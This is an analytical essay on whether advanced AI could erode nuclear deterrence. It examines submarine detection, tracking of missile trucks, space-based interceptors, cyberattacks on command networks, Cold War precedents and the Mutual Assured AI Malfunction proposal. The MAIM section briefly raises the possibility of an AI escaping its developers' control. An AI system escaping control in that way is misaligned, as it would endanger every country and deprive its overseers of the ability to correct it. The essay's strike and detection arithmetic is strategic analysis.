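| Sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The ranges are wide because the sea varies so much. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change of direction can make sound fade 100 to 1,000 times as much. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has recently made the water about ten times noisier every decade. Stefanick thinks such differences can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work to make submarines quieter have.

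Stefanick then calculates how long a search would take. Ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines that patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either Russia or China. His assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and face no interference. At 10 kilometres an hour, the two hunters in each fifth sweep 400 square kilometres an hour and need 63 days to cover it.

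That would be enough only if the target stayed still. A moving submarine can slip into water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after *t* days is about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. Even then, the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent, and raising that to 95 per cent would take about 290 days. The hunters would also have to keep following each submarine they found until they had found the last one. American submarines have far more room. The same ten hunters would take almost seven months to sweep 10 million square kilometres once, and American submarines can use several times that area.

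Better software would speed up the search by letting each hunter detect submarines from further away. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the range means recognising a signal a quarter as strong. To cut the search from 180 days to 18, AI would have to recognise signals a hundredth as strong as today's software can. That would be an enormous improvement, but no larger than the seasonal change in the South China Sea's noise. Stefanick expects the gains from signal processing to be too small even to make up for quieter submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

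### Other ways to find a submarine

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull from about a kilometre away, and some developers claim that quantum versions could do so from six kilometres. But a magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a range six times as long requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive, and Stefanick points out that a more sensitive instrument would be easier to fool with a decoy. Radar satellites can sometimes see a submarine's wake on the surface, but mainly when the submarine is moving fast at shallow depth in light winds, and missile submarines travel slowly and deep. Satellites could shine lasers into the water, but clouds block them, and clouds cover on average between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

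An attacker might instead follow submarines with underwater drones, each handing over to another before its battery ran out. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call its replacement from 10 kilometres away, which is generous because a call that loud might alert the submarine. Placing a drone every 10 kilometres across 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. At a million dollars each, a low price for a machine that has to cross an ocean quietly, the first 100,000 would cost $100 billion. A superpower with AI-run factories might manage that. Stefanick observes, however, that the number needed depends on how far the drones can communicate in secret, not on how long they can stay at sea. Doubling the communication distance would cut the 100,000 to 25,000.

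The hunted side can use the same sensors with less effort. It can put them on the seabed near its own coast and connect them by cable. It can also use active sonar, whose loud pulses would give away an intruder that used it. While an American submarine searches Chinese waters, China's sensors are searching for it. If they detect intruders three times as quickly as the American submarine detects its target, China has a 75 per cent chance of detecting the other side first. Stefanick therefore expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them.

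### How far the submarine evidence goes

The Cold War record is a reason not to be too confident in these calculations, because a navy that follows a submarine out of port does not have to search for it. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as saying that during part of the Cold War the United States knew where every Soviet missile submarine was and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. Stefanick thinks such an advantage is very unlikely to return. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and the submarines they would have to follow have become quieter.

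More seriously for the debate about superintelligence, his 20-year forecast relies partly on the United States, China and Russia improving their sensors and software in parallel. If the United States alone had superintelligent engineers, they might build a quieter vessel for hunting submarines, or a drone with a better power source, before China could respond. The United States would still have to search the same area of water and hear submarines over the same noise, so it would need a large fleet, a far more sensitive sensor or a way to follow submarines from port.

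Some researchers are much more worried. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) analysed detection from first principles in *Transparent Oceans?*, and warned in their subtitle that the task of avoiding it "may be insuperable". Chen, in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, reports a similar claim from the Chinese defence industry. Even a 5 per cent survival chance would leave a good deal of deterrence intact. If ten American submarines were at sea, each with that chance independently, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. China has also put effort into finding submarines. Horowitz (2026) described its Transparent Oceans initiative in testimony to a US congressional commission, but called his conclusions tentative because so little about it is public.

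Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where, which could reconcile some of these views. American submarines are among the quietest in the world and sail straight into open ocean, so the evidence that they can stay hidden is strong. China's are noisier and have to pass American and Japanese sensors to reach the Pacific. They can avoid those sensors by staying in protected waters near home, but hunters then have a smaller area to search.

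### Missile trucks and old sightings

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument for the searcher in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that more accurate weapons have made silos easier to destroy and that better sensors have made mobile forces easier to find. Their example of a hunt for missile trucks is North Korea, a small country with few roads. It shows that a poor state's launchers may be in danger, but Russia and China have far more territory in which to hide theirs. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) presents AI and the search for launchers as parts of a new arms race.

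An attacker must bombard a larger area if a truck drives faster or was last seen longer ago. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) criticises the debate for neglecting how an attacker's beliefs about a truck's position change over time. If a truck drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after its last sighting, and one warhead destroys every truck within a distance *r*, the attacker needs roughly (*vt*/*r*)² warheads. The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and, for illustration, a destructive radius of five kilometres. It ignores the overlap between blasts, which would increase the number of warheads needed by about a fifth.

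| Time from last sighting to impact | Area to cover | Warheads per truck | Warheads for 130 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 64 | 8,320 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 16 | 2,080 |
| 15 minutes | 310 km² | 4 | 520 |

Halving the time between taking a satellite image and the missile's arrival cuts the number of warheads needed by three-quarters, so fast analysis is very valuable to an attacker. Suppose analysts need 35 minutes to find a truck in an image and a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. If AI made the analysis instantaneous, the attacker would need 11 warheads per truck instead of 64. For China's 130 or so mobile launchers, the total would fall from 8,320 to about 1,440. Faster analysis could not reduce it further, because the missile would still take 25 minutes to arrive. That total is still more than the 1,080 deployed warheads the United States would have left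 after attacking China's silos, but software that could rule out half of the area where each truck might be would close the gap.

All this assumes that the attacker has recently sighted every truck. Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy scholar, studied what that would require in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. He designed fleets of radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night, and simulated how often they would detect moving trucks. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about the trucks' locations would grow between detections, and how many warheads the attacker would need to cover the resulting areas. His test cases were attacks on a major nuclear power and a lesser one. He found that tracking the trucks would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that are cheap or already available could defeat the system.

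The price is the weaker part of his case, because if Pimpale is right that AI could make satellites ten times cheaper, the cost would fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, well within a superpower's budget. The countermeasures would still be cheap, though. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars overestimate the danger because they implicitly assume that countries operate their missile trucks badly. He said a country could easily make its trucks survivable with simple changes to how it operates them.

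MacDonald shows that a careful country can protect its trucks, but Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker would not need to track them. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, compared China's DF-31 missile with a radar satellite system that the United States was then considering. Li doubted that the satellites could track the launchers continuously if China took fairly simple precautions, but thought the American arsenal was so large that the launchers might not survive anyway. He concluded that neither government could be completely confident. That would be enough for Fearon's version of deterrence, which only requires the attacker to doubt that it will succeed.

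### The few minutes in which a missile's engines burn

A missile shield has to find and hit missiles after launch, so the state firing its surviving missiles is now the one trying to evade detection. Winter-Levy thinks that state has large advantages because it can fire from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, send many missiles and decoys at once, or attack the defences themselves. He says most experts agree with him, and he recommends a paper on this contest by the physicist Laura Grego.

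Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release decoys. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, an independent assessment of the interceptors planned for the American shield, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) identify this burn time as a key factor in how many the United States would need. They estimate that a fleet would have several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to launch. That would be only a "down payment", because satellites fall out of orbit and need replacing. If each lasted five years, a fleet of 10,000 would need 2,000 replacements a year.

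A simplified calculation shows why burn time matters so much. An interceptor can reach only targets within a distance *r*, which is its speed multiplied by the burn time left after the defence has detected the missile and decided to fire. If interceptors are spread evenly around the Earth at a distance *R* from its centre, keeping one within reach of any launch site takes about 4(*R*/*r*)² of them. The table assumes an average interceptor speed of four kilometres a second and an *R* of 6,800 kilometres.

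| Missile's burn time | Interceptors needed if the decision takes 60 seconds | If it takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 360 | 260 |
| 3 minutes | 800 | 510 |
| 2 minutes | 3,200 | 1,400 |

These figures are for stopping a single missile with one interceptor, and they ignore failures. AI could help by speeding up the decision. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, saving 30 seconds would cut the number of interceptors needed by more than a third. But if the rival then built a missile that burned for two minutes, the defence would need 1,400 interceptors, more than before AI helped. Replacing the rival's missiles would take years, so a leader with a fast enough start could still gain a temporary advantage.

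Stein and colleagues also find that Russia and China could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures, and conclude that space-based interceptors would be expensive and brittle. This suggests that the retaliating state has the advantage if it can fire many missiles. The evidence is weaker against Pimpale's combination of a first strike and a shield, because a state with only a handful of missiles left has fewer ways to overwhelm the defence.

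### Whether any computer could combine all the clues

Sonar, satellites and spies would each give an attacker fragments of information, and the attacker would have to work out which fragments belonged to the same submarine or truck. Geist doubts that any computer could do this, partly because, Geist argues, the task is computationally intractable, meaning that the number of possible explanations grows too fast for any computer to handle. Geist and Moon (2025), in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, look more broadly for limits on any computer, however intelligent.

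If a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs them again after they have moved, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks between the two pictures. With a third picture there are about 13 trillion, and with five there are more than 10²⁶. A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most experts believe that none exists.

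This guarantee concerns the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. Air traffic systems match radar echoes to aircraft by discarding unlikely combinations, which does not guarantee the best possible answer but works well enough to keep aircraft apart. NP-hardness alone therefore does not rule out a superintelligence tracking missile trucks.

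An attacker may not need to solve the matching problem. If all ten trucks carry missiles, it only has to know where they are now, not which is which. Matching becomes important when nine of the ten are dummies and a spy has identified the real one at its base. If the trucks then mingle in a tunnel, the attacker has to target all ten or work out which one it was following. The defender can also choose its movements to make matching as hard as possible, a difficulty air traffic controllers don't face.

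How accurate an approximation must be depends on whether the attacker wants to escape retaliation entirely or only to limit the damage. Even a program that located 99 per cent of 300 launchers would miss three.

Geist's other reason, that too much information is missing, is more convincing. Stefanick notes that a tracking system that receives too many false alarms can lose its targets "even with unlimited computing resources". The explanation that best fits the data may be wrong, because a string of false alarms can look exactly like a moving submarine. But the number of false alarms a system can handle varies, and Stefanick says nobody can state a general limit without specifying the sensors, the surroundings and the target's behaviour. An attacker with better sensors could tolerate more deception. Geist is right that intelligence cannot replace missing data, but he has not shown that attackers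 will always lack the data they need.

### Cyber tests and nuclear command networks

The AI Security Institute tests that showed Chinese models only months behind American ones are also evidence that AI is improving quickly at hacking. It is therefore unwise to assume that a network is safe just because attacking it would take a human expert 20 hours.

Tests of AI hacking are much weaker evidence about nuclear command networks. Test designers include exploitable flaws, because a network without any would not distinguish a good model from a bad one. The score therefore measures how well a model exploits existing weaknesses, not how likely a real command network is to have them. The test network also has no active defenders, and the model starts with a connection to it, which an isolated system may not offer.

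A test can also allow several attempts. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But an attacker who failed against a nuclear command network might not get a second chance, because the victim could treat the attempt as the start of a war. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker would probably need continuous access to the network, which would give the victim more time to discover the intrusion. If the chance of discovery were 2 per cent a month, the chance of being caught within a year would be 22 per cent.

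Nuclear states also send their orders by several routes that use different frequencies and software. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of blocking them all. A flaw shared by all five would make the attack much easier, and outsiders cannot know whether one exists. The cyber tests are good evidence that ordinary networks are in more danger than they were a year ago, but they don't settle whether AI could cut off a nuclear force. This remains the part of the debate with the least evidence on either side.

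### Measurements that would move each dispute

Navies could test AI sonar by running old and new software on the same recordings and comparing how far away each detected a slow submarine at the same rate of false alarms. A gain of a few decibels would support Sanchez's argument, while a gain of 20 decibels, a factor of 100, would seriously undermine it. A sea trial against a crew trying to hide would be stronger evidence, because a submarine in a recording can't respond to the search. Measuring how far underwater drones can communicate without being heard would show whether following submarines takes 100,000 drones or a few thousand.

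The equivalent measurement for missile trucks is the time between a satellite system's reliable sightings of the same truck when the truck's crew uses netting, decoys and random movement. Intervals of a few minutes would support Lieber and Press, while several hours would support MacDonald. The test would also have to count the trucks the system never saw, so the organisers would need their own record of where every truck had been.

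| Dispute | What to measure | Result that would favour the searcher or the shield | Result that would favour the hider or the retaliating state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Interceptions in a test with several missiles and unfamiliar decoys | Most warheads destroyed at the first attempt | Success only when the defenders know the decoys in advance |
| Space-based interceptors | Cost of each interceptor in orbit, its lifetime, and the burn time of new missiles | Costs fall faster than burn times | Short-burning missiles arrive before cheap interceptors |
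| Combining sensor data | Errors as a rival team adds decoys and false signals | Errors stay below one in several thousand | Errors rise sharply, and more computing power does not reduce them |
| Command networks | Success at the first attempt against an isolated copy with active defenders | Frequent success without detection | Failure or early detection, even by models that do well on ordinary networks |

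## Whether a threatened state could notice and respond in time

A navy whose sonar suddenly became a hundred times more sensitive would have good reason to keep the improvement secret. The country whose submarines it was hunting would keep sending them to the same waters, and would not build even cheap countermeasures, until it realised it needed them. The defender's advantages in hiding and moving are therefore worth much less if it learns of the danger late.

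### Two speeds

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, it is vulnerable for a time. A fast takeoff could cause this, but so could ordinary AI progress if the state's bureaucracy or politics were slow enough.

Suppose an attacker needs *a* months to build a new capability, and its rival notices *n* months after the work begins and then needs *c* months to put a countermeasure in place. The rival is vulnerable for *n* + *c* − *a* months, or not at all if the result is zero or negative. The calculation for rivals with similar AI assumed that the defender waited until its AI had caught up. This one applies to measures such as netting and random movement, which a state can adopt as soon as it sees the need. Any numbers used with this formula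 are invented.

| Attacker's project | Time to build (*a*) | Rival notices after (*n*) | Time to counter (*c*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors across the ocean | 36 months | 6 months | 24 months | None |
| Sensors across the ocean | 36 months | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Better analysis of existing data | 3 months | At once | 3 months | None |
| Better analysis of existing data | 3 months | 24 months | 3 months | 24 months |

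A defender that is slow to notice an attacker's project still has some time to respond if the project is slow, but almost none if it is fast. If the attacker needs only software, the defender will be unaware that anything has changed for nearly all of the time it has to respond. A state can avoid depending on its own alertness by keeping its forces dispersed all the time, if it can tolerate the wear and accidents.

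### What a rival can see

Winter-Levy expects other states to notice large construction projects, such as covering the ocean with sensors or building a national missile shield. Ships would have to lay the sensors, factories would have to make tens of thousands of drones, and radar could count interceptors as they reached orbit.

Better analysis of data a state already collects would leave no such trace. The same satellites would pass overhead on the same schedule, but software on the ground would find trucks that human analysts had missed. Winter-Levy thinks a hidden breakthrough of this kind could open a larger window of vulnerability than an industrial build-up.

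In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains that AI is harder to watch than missiles because outsiders can count launchers, but progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is a little more hopeful in another chapter. He writes that governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have, because large data centres need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But he adds that one country may secretly control a data centre in another, that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that outsiders can't tell whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

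A secret advantage is less useful than an open one for intimidating a rival. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that a state may be unable to use a new technology on a small scale without letting its adversaries learn from it and respond. If the United States shadowed a few Chinese missile trucks to show that it could, China would change how it moved the rest. A hidden ability to find launchers is therefore mainly useful for a surprise attack, or for limiting damage once a war has begun. In Pimpale's scenario, by contrast, the leader builds its forces openly and the rival gives in without a fight.

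### The tracking of Soviet submarines

Winter-Levy relies on a Cold War example from Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015). In the 1960s, the missiles on Soviet submarines could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so boats based in the western Soviet Union had to sail through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within range.

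The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer and stay trapped there, so they can travel hundreds of miles without fading much. SOSUS could not pinpoint a submarine, but it could tell patrol aircraft and quiet American attack submarines roughly where to look. An attack submarine would meet a Soviet boat on its way out and sometimes follow it for its entire patrol. If it lost the trail, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. The Americans followed so closely that in 1970 alone they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times.

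Accounts differ on how long the American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines lasted. Long and Green report that American submariners' "happy time" was the late 1960s and early 1970s. The balance began to shift by the late 1970s or early 1980s, when quieter Soviet boats entered service, but Winter-Levy says the advantage lasted into the 1980s, and Pimpale says the US Navy could still track almost all Soviet missile submarines in 1983. Even by the shortest of these estimates, Soviet submarines were exposed for several years.

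The Soviet Union responded by building missiles with a longer range, so that its submarines no longer had to pass the listening posts. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Typhoon class, launched in 1980, carried 20 missiles with a range of 5,000 nautical miles, enough to hit Los Angeles from the Barents Sea. The submarines could stay in "bastions", areas near home that Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines defended. Some bastions were in the Arctic. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains that the noise of moving ice there hampers sonar and confuses homing torpedoes, and that hunters can hardly use aircraft or surface ships. Stefanick points out that a navy guarding its missile submarines cannot use the same ships elsewhere.

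The United States then planned to enter the bastions. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the navy's plans in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a world war. The Soviet response had made the submarines much harder to hunt, but not completely safe.

### What Moscow knew

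According to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the American advantage depended on Soviet submarines staying noisy and continuing to patrol the open sea, and on the Soviet navy not knowing how often the Americans were following them.

The Soviet navy must have known about some of the trailing, since a captain whose submarine has just collided with another can guess that he was being followed. It also knew that its older boats were badly placed. Rule (2013), in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, quotes Russian researchers on the long voyages these boats had to make before they could begin a patrol. Moscow probably did not know how extensive the trailing was. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, helped it find out. He began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. The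 Soviet navy used his material and other intelligence to revise its war plans.

Responding therefore depended less on noticing than the formula suggests. Longer-range missiles were attractive even to a navy that nobody was following, so the Soviet Union could begin to escape American tracking before it understood how bad the problem was. A state threatened by AI might be similarly lucky if it was already modernising its forces for other reasons. China's new silos and early-warning satellites, for example, would make it less dependent on its missile trucks even if it never learned that the United States could find them.

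The United States, which had the advantage, also overestimated it. American officials had expected to defeat the Soviet navy easily, but in the late 1970s and early 1980s they learned from new intelligence sources that they would lose more submarines than they had thought, and they rewrote their war plan. A leader who attacked during the supposed window of advantage would have relied on the earlier, more optimistic plan.

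### Lessons from the Cold War window

Long and Green claim only that American intelligence was much better than most experts believed. They take no position on whether a first strike would have worked at any point. Tracking submarines did not help destroy the Soviet missiles in hardened silos, and crews could launch some of those missiles within minutes in a crisis. The Soviet Union could take years to fix its submarines because the rest of its arsenal still protected it. Britain would have no such protection while it fixed its submarines, because they carry all its nuclear weapons.

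Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The evidence is also limited to tracking in peacetime, when neither side was shooting at the other's submarines, aircraft or microphones.

Outside experts have underestimated how well a government could locate its rival's nuclear forces, which is a problem for defenders of deterrence. In the 1950s, strategists at the RAND Corporation assumed that the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. In fact, American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had combined their accounts with captured wartime photographs. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, wrote in 1960 that the Soviet bombers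 were "sitting ducks" because it took six to eight hours just to load them. Like most of those strategists, Stefanick and MacDonald rely on public information for their reassuring conclusions about submarines and missile trucks. They may be right, but governments may know things about the nuclear balance that their calculations leave out.

Conducting those 300,000 interviews and building a listening network in the Atlantic each took years, so the Cold War cannot show how a defender would cope with an attacker who needed only months.

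### The danger before a window opens

Cotton-Barratt argues that the most dangerous moment may come before any state can disarm another. States mostly keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and they avoid starting nuclear wars because they expect retaliation. If one state pulls so far ahead that nobody could ever punish it, it loses these reasons for restraint. A rival that sees this coming may conclude that it has to fight while it still can.

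Brundage similarly argues that if a government believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even if its information is incomplete. He notes that the relative calm of the later Cold War followed decades of experience, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. AI might change the balance within weeks or months, leaving no time to build anything comparable.

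Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that what leaders believe matters more than what the technology can do. He mentions Japan in 1941, which desperation drove into a disastrous war. But Japan's leaders could hope for a long war in the Pacific and a negotiated peace. A state that attacked the United States with nuclear weapons today would expect to lose its own cities the same day.

A simple comparison suggests that an early attack would probably not be nuclear. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will gain a disarming capability, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would then use it to dominate or destroy the country. Waiting therefore carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the government regards domination as about as bad as nuclear war, starting a nuclear war makes no sense, because it would raise the chance of disaster from 20 per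 cent to near-certainty.

A smaller step could make sense, however. Sabotaging the rival's data centres, shooting down its satellites or seizing a disputed island might stop its progress or force it to negotiate. The government would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of such a step leading to nuclear war if the step was sure to work, and about 11 per cent if it had an even chance of working. Both figures are far higher than any government would tolerate in a normal year. A state that fears losing its deterrent is therefore more likely to risk a limited action that escalates than to launch its missiles deliberately. This fits Fearon's worry about severe crises.

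A state may fear a rival's lead that does not exist. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and later that it was ahead in missiles. Long and Green recount that photographs from U-2 spy planes ended the bomber scare and satellites ended the missile scare. Better intelligence about a rival's forces can therefore end an unfounded fear. Photographs will be less help with AI, since they cannot show how good a program is at finding trucks that carry missiles.

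Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology could do militarily. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies get more attention and want to impress investors. He also doubts that China would necessarily panic. Its leaders might be content to let American companies make the advances first and then copy them, believing that China would be better at applying the technology.

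### How fast AI might advance

The collection, published in September 2025, contains widely differing forecasts of how soon AI will advance. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, assumed that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s and thought that governments, economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

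For a threatened state, the date superintelligence arrives matters less than how fast AI improves just before and after. Fast takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. The loop accelerates if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. The table assumes that the leader's AI takes 12 months to double in ability the first time and that its rival follows the same path seven months later, which is the average Chinese lag Epoch AI has measured.

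| Each doubling takes | Leader's advantage after five doublings | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| The same time as the last | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 30% less time than the last | 4 times | 46 times |

The rival is always seven months behind. It remains close to the leader if progress slows or stays steady, but falls far behind if progress accelerates, because the leader then completes its last five doublings in under six months, before the rival has finished its fifth.

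The time needed for each doubling would have to keep shrinking to show that the feedback loop had taken hold. One unusually fast year would not be enough, because a new method or a large investment could have the same effect once. A growing share of a laboratory's work being done by AI is also weak evidence, because a company could hand nearly all its programming to AI and still advance at the old rate if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for computing power. A 46-fold advantage in AI ability would not make submarines 46 times easier to find, since the sea would be as noisy as before.

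Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between major powers to stay too small for anyone to exploit. They add that a state with a temporary lead would not know how large it was or how long it would last, which would discourage drastic action. Their argument is persuasive if progress is steady. If it accelerates, the leader's advantage would grow so quickly that it might become obvious, at least to the leader.

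Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can only guess at each other's abilities, so a faster race might be safer if rivals could observe its progress. A shorter period of guessing would leave fewer years in which a mistaken fear could start a war. But in Winter-Levy's comparison, faster AI progress also leaves the defender less time to adapt. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a state that had just learned to find its rival's missile trucks would not want to reveal that.

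### Signs that a window is opening

A threatened state would have to piece together indirect evidence, most of which has an innocent explanation.

| Observation | Why it would be worrying | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack submarines keep appearing near its missile submarines | The rival may have a new way to find or follow them | Coincidence, or more foreign patrols in the area |
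| Its own AI suddenly finds far more of its own trucks in satellite images | A rival with better AI can probably find at least as many | The software had hints about where to look |
| The rival mass-produces interceptors or underwater drones | It may be preparing to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, or to follow submarines | It may be worried about a different country |
| The rival's data centres do a growing amount of work that outsiders cannot account for | It may have started a secret military project | Companies also keep commercial work secret |
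| Each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last | A lag of a few months may soon mean a large difference in ability | A temporary surge in investment |

The test on the state's own trucks is the most useful for detecting an invisible advance, because it requires no information from inside the rival's government. The state could repeat it monthly with its latest AI. If the software found 10 per cent of the trucks in January and 40 per cent in June, the state would have good reason to change how it moved them. But a state seven months behind in AI might learn in June what its rival had been able to do since November, so it should act on the trend before its own software can find every truck.

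No single sign would justify much confidence. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a window is opening, then sees a sign that would appear 80 per cent of the time if this were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance rises only to about 17 per cent. Three such signs would raise it to about 77 per cent if they were independent, but a general increase in a rival's military spending could produce several of them at once.

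A 17 per cent chance is easily enough to justify hanging more netting, moving trucks more often or sending another submarine to sea, but even a 77 per cent chance would be a poor reason to start a war, especially because a window may affect only one part of the arsenal.

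## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the nuclear deterrence it relies on

A state that fears losing its deterrent could attack the AI project that threatens it. Such an attack would be far more provocative than hanging nets over its own roads, but far less provocative than launching missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this option. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and they argue that a state that expects this will not try. They also want governments to strengthen the arrangement, because they think it is safer than an unrestrained race.

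### Who would sabotage what

Under MAIM, a state attacks first to stop a rival from finishing an AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction (MAD). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the proposal's critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and a small lead can grow quickly. The AI might also escape its developers' control, which would endanger every country, including allies of the country that developed it.

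A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI project. It could then secretly sabotage the project, openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, and bomb them if that failed. The next step would be broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to stop, and each step shows that the saboteur is serious.

To make the process less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. States would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike killed few people, and would not protect them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a race. They would also let rivals verify what the data centres were doing. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable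 to the other's missiles. Delaney extends this logic to cybersecurity. He writes that a government that favoured MAIM should not give its laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals that can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking have less reason to bomb it.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

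### The arsenals behind the threat

If a country without nuclear weapons bombed an American data centre, the United States could destroy that country's air force or overthrow its government. China could bomb the same data centre and expect a more restrained response, because it might destroy several American cities if the United States launched an all-out attack. A country therefore needs a secure nuclear arsenal, or an ally with one, before it can threaten a nuclear power's AI projects with much confidence.

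The US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 are a poor guide to whether China would risk bombing data centres in Virginia. They show that a much stronger state will attack a weaker one's weapons programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the United States does.

The victim's nuclear arsenal also limits how far the saboteur can go. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to choose an attack harmful enough to delay American AI but not to provoke a nuclear response, and the United States would face the same limit when it retaliated.

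Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. When neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer fighting a small one. India and Pakistan fought over mountain posts at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line that divides Kashmir. So nuclear powers can keep a conflict limited. But an AI project that might decide which country would dominate the other would matter much more to both than the posts at Kargil did.

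Fear of nuclear war thus protects the saboteur but also discourages it from acting. In Fearon's auction, the side that cares more can bid higher. That would favour China if it was fighting for its independence and the United States for supremacy. But if Washington believed that pausing would let China win the race, both sides would care about the same amount, and neither could count on the other to give way.

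### A motive that undermines the method

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resort to sabotage largely because superintelligence might end nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast that a superintelligence might design a missile defence good enough to end MAD, which he called "totally destabilizing". But in the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he calls overturning MAD "a high bar".

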